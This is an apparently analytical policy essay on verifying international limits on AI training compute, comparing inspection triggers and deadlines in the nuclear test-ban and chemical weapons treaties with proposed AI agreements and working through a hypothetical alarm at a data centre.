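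After a request for an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, the suspected state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the treaty's Executive Council must decide within 96 hours. At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote in favour, so 22 members can stop an inspection by voting against it or not voting. Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives them another 72 hours to start work, so up to nine days can pass between the request and the first measurement.

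The inspectors may stay for 60 days, or 130 with an extension, and may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, according to FAS. They must report progress within 25 days, after which a majority of the council can end the search.

The vote filters out weak requests, and a state that makes an abusive one may have to pay for the preparations or lose its right to request inspections for a time. But the process is slow, and a suspect's allies could block a justified visit. The delay does less harm after an underground explosion, because radioactive gas can seep out for weeks. The council has never had to vote, because the treaty isn't in force.

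*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all the council's members vote within 12 hours to block it, which they may do only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice. The accuser can instead begin with written questions, which the other state has ten days to answer.

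This rule removes most of the delay and makes it hard for allies to protect a suspect. It also lets through more requests that are mistaken but not frivolous or abusive. After the inspection, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one. No state has requested a challenge inspection, although governments have accused one another of violations. An accuser must name a suspect in front of the other members, may have to reveal intelligence and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. These drawbacks probably discourage requests more than any voting rule does. If states never use the procedure, potential violators may stop fearing it.

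The IAEA can avoid some of this awkwardness because many of its visits are routine. Scher and colleagues cite its 1997 Model Additional Protocol, which provides for "complementary access" to look for undeclared nuclear material. Inspectors can interview operators during these visits, and requesting a visit isn't an accusation.

The IAEA also has the right to request special inspections but has rarely done so. It requested one in North Korea in 1993 after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, so the technical question went unanswered and became an open dispute.

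### Inspections and shutdowns in the AI proposals

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give inspectors continuous access to declared data centres. If its technical body decided it couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to power them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. An honest operator would have a strong reason to resolve doubts quickly. Under the test-ban and chemical weapons treaties, by contrast, the suspected activity can continue while diplomats argue.

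Whether operators could tolerate automatic shutdowns depends on the false-alarm rate. Suppose every alarm closed a site for two days. If 100 sites had 36 false alarms a year between them, they would lose 72 of their 36,500 combined days of operation, or 0.2%. But if each five-minute reading could trigger a shutdown, every site would have nearly three false alarms a day and would almost never run.

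The draft has a separate procedure for disputes between states. A state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows twice as long for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues say even five days may be too long.

If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the complaining state could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

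The weak point is the council, which would start with only the United States and China as members and would decide by consensus. If one suspected the other, it would need the other's consent to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by excluding both the accusing and the accused state from the decision, but here that would leave nobody to decide. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors.

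Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this. Their draft lets the council add members, and both countries would use their intelligence services to run their own verification. As a last resort, it also permits "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware. Because a blocked inspection could lead to these far more dangerous actions, there is good reason to change the voting rule.

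Daley's proposal gives the technical staff a larger part in the decision. A joint technical secretariat would compare operators' records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and could request access. The two governments would agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. A late declaration might settle some cases, because his agreement requires states to declare large runs but doesn't ban them. Under a ban, declaring a prohibited run late wouldn't make it legal.

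### Managed access in a server hall

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* provides for managed access, in which the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

These protections suit a chemical plant, where the computers may have nothing to do with the violation, but in a data centre the evidence is on the computers. Inspectors can learn very little from a covered server with nobody logged in.

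The convention also allows random selective access, which would suit a data centre much better. Inspectors choose a random sample of buildings or rooms, and the host opens only those. A site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers of eight chips each. If a hidden run used 1% of the servers, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one server used in the run, and the host would expose only 2.4% of its servers. The host would have to keep the work and data on every server unchanged until inspectors had chosen, and inspectors would still need a sealed way to examine each chosen server without reading unrelated secrets.

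The rules for leaving the site would also need to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors check vehicles on their way out, but not people or their private cars. A trained model can fit on a drive in someone's pocket, so Scher and colleagues would allow searches of people. A model can also be sent out over a cable, so the verifier would need a gateway on the network too.

### What remains after a run stops

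An operator can stop a run in seconds and delete its files soon afterwards. This ends the violation for the moment, but the operator may have kept a copy of the partly trained model and could resume training elsewhere.

The contents of a chip's memory can disappear when the chip loses power or loads something new, and the operator can delete files from its disks. Evidence that the verifier collected before the alarm, such as sensor readings and hashes of network traffic, is the most likely to survive. If the operator can't later produce the data behind a hash, the verifier knows that data is missing.

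An agreement should require operators to keep the data behind each hash for a fixed period, and should treat failure to produce it as a breach, with some allowance for broken disks. Otherwise, a guilty operator would usually be better off deleting everything than cooperating.

A slow procedure also gives a training run more time to continue. The table applies the deadlines to the cluster in the earlier example, whose 100,000 H100s together perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and need 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

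| Procedure | Longest wait for access | Compute added | Share of the 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention, most declared facilities | 39 hours | 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 6% |
| Chemical convention, other sites | 5 days | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 17% |
| Scher and colleagues' draft, explanation followed by inspection | 6 days, plus the council's decision | At least 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 21% |
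| Test-ban treaty | 9 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 31% |

The chemical convention's times start when the host receives notice and assume that inspectors arrive 12 hours later. For a declared facility, the host has 24 hours after inspectors arrive to bring them to the site, and up to three more hours to brief them. For other sites, it has 108 hours after they arrive to let them in.

Under any of these procedures, inspectors could reach the site before a run of 10^26 FLOP finished if the alarm came on the first day. None would be fast enough for a limit of 10^24, which the cluster would pass in seven hours. To prevent a violation of that limit, a verifier would have to be able to stop the chips before it knew what caused the alarm.

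### From a question to a visit

Under both treaties, inspectors should start with the least intrusive procedures. A compute agreement could take the same approach in five steps that combine parts of the proposals above. The deadlines in this table are illustrative and run from the alarm.

| Step | Deadline | What inspectors could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, with an order to preserve records | 6 hours | Whether the operator has an explanation they can test | Whether the explanation is true |
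| Logs | 12 hours | Whether records of jobs, network traffic and power agree | Whether the recorded jobs really ran |
| Re-execution of a sample | 36 hours | Whether the sampled work produces the recorded results | What ran outside the records |
| Sensor check | 48 hours | Whether the instrument works and its reference is complete | What the chips did earlier |
| Visit | 72 hours | Whether chips, cables, seals and stored data match the declaration | What the operator has already removed |

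The verifier has to order the operator to preserve records at the same time as it asks its first question, because the question warns a guilty operator that the verifier has noticed something, and the operator might then destroy evidence. An honest operator loses little by complying.

Part of the sensor check could also begin in the first hour. Kimpson's monitor raised the alarm a median of three seconds after hidden training began, so running known training for a few minutes would show whether a similar instrument still worked. A complete check takes longer because someone must inspect the seals and compare the probe with a second instrument.

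Re-execution in 36 hours is possible only if a suitable facility already exists. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends starting research on it early. Even with the facility, a matching sample wouldn't rule out hidden work on the same chips.

According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, such checks would slow training substantially only if at least one of three conditions held: proofs of work or memory use accounted for more than 95% of computation, operators wiped the chips' memory every few minutes, or re-execution left less than 0.01% of the capacity for hidden messages. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

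Memory wipes might still be useful while the verifier investigates. The site could keep serving users by reloading its declared model after each wipe, while a hidden run would lose any progress not saved elsewhere. Scher and colleagues' draft also allows limits on the speed of connections between chips, which would hamper training more than inference. Either measure would disrupt an honest operator less than a complete shutdown. But a wipe destroys evidence, so the verifier would first need a record of the memory's contents.

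### One alarm, worked through

Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s has declared only a chatbot service, under an agreement that prohibits undeclared runs above 10^26 FLOP. At 9:00 on a Monday, the building's power begins to rise and fall about once a second. An alarm goes off at 9:10, after two five-minute readings in a row look less like permitted work than any of the verifier's 5,000 simulated examples. If the whole site is training, it has performed 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP by then.

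The verifier sends its query and preservation order at 10:10. By 15:00 the operator has replied that new software now processes users' requests in large batches that start and finish together, and that nobody updated the declaration. Batches can produce this kind of rhythm, but a guilty operator could give the same answer.

The gateway logs arrive that evening and show normal traffic. Based on the figure that Cankaya and colleagues assumed in their gateway design, a site of this size would normally send out about 200 million tokens per second, but almost none if it had switched entirely to training. The logs therefore rule out a complete switch, but not a smaller training run alongside the chatbot.

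By Tuesday evening the verifier has re-executed 300 randomly chosen records, and all of them match. It can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records are false. If the records also account for all the chips' time, any hidden run has at most about 1% of the site's capacity, which would amount to 10^24 FLOP over 29 days. That bound is good enough for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but not for one of 10^24.

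On Wednesday morning the operator runs the old and new software in turn while the verifier watches the meter. The rhythm appears only with the new software. The operator corrects its declaration, and the case closes after 48 hours without a full inspection. If the whole site had been training, it would have reached 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP by then, or 7% of the total for the 29-day run.

To keep the batches' new rhythm from masking a later training run, the verifier could ask the operator to stagger the batches, or could rely on probes at the chips.

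Now suppose the site did start training at 9:00, and the operator stopped the run when the query arrived at 10:10. The run has reached 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.2% of 10^26. The operator says the site was closed for maintenance, but the meter shows nearly full power while the gateway shows almost no outgoing text. The operator can't produce the data behind the hashes that taps inside the cluster recorded during those 70 minutes.

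Inspectors arrive on Thursday morning and find clean disks. They can show that the chips did a large amount of undeclared work and that the operator failed to keep the required records, but they can't prove that it intended to exceed 10^26 FLOP, or even that it was training a model. If the agreement counts missing records as a breach, this evidence is enough for a finding. Without that rule, the case would probably end in a stalemate. A proportionate response to the breach would be closer monitoring, the mildest of the measures Scher and colleagues list.

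### Automatic, voted or rationed?

An automatic trigger is fast and spares governments from having to accuse one another. It would suit the early steps at declared sites, where a mistaken query takes a few hours of staff time. It is riskier for visits, because engineers would in effect decide when foreign inspectors enter a country. The host would then press for a less sensitive monitor, and the verifier for a more sensitive one.

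A vote lets governments consider evidence that a sensor can't measure, such as intelligence reports or a history of honest mistakes. But it also slows the decision and lets alliances influence it. For a visit to a declared site, the chemical convention's rule seems better than the test-ban treaty's, because evidence may be disappearing and the operator has already accepted monitoring. The council would need enough members without a stake in the dispute, which a body made up of the United States and China would not have.

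Inspection quotas make most sense for undeclared sites. No meter will have raised an alarm there, so a request to inspect will probably be based on intelligence, and the host has more reason to fear a search for unrelated secrets. With a limit of 20 visits a year, the host would know the most it could face. Visits that follow an unresolved alarm at a declared site shouldn't count towards the limit, or an operator could use it up by making careless declarations that set off alarms.

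AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspections of whole laboratories, which would make the choice of trigger less important. It argues that these could enforce detailed limits on AI development, and that China would have a strong incentive to agree if the United States slowed down first and offered a reciprocal audit. Inspectors already in a laboratory could investigate an alarm within minutes. They would also see far more than a power meter records, so the proposal depends on governments being more afraid of AI than of revealing their laboratories' work.

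### What exercises could settle

A trial could show how many alarms need a visit. Organisers would give one team a cluster and have it imitate honest mistakes in its declarations, fit faulty probes and carry out authorised hidden training. A second team would receive the alarms without their causes and work through the five steps. If it cleared all of 59 innocent alarms without a visit, the organisers could be 95% confident that the steps would clear at least 95% of such alarms. The number of hidden training runs it wrongly cleared would matter just as much.

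Another exercise could measure how fast evidence disappears. The operator's team would stop a run and delete what it could, and inspectors would arrive after an hour in one trial, a day in another and nine days in a third. If they found equally little each time, faster visits would not preserve evidence, and the money would be better spent on collecting records in advance. If they found much more after a day than after nine, the test-ban timetable would be too slow.

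Officials should take part too, and practise making decisions on incomplete evidence within the 12 hours allowed by the chemical convention and the 96 hours allowed by the test-ban treaty. Before negotiating an inspection quota, the United States and China could use these trials to estimate how many alarms a year would remain unexplained, and how likely they would be to visit the site of a real violation with three, seven or 20 inspections.
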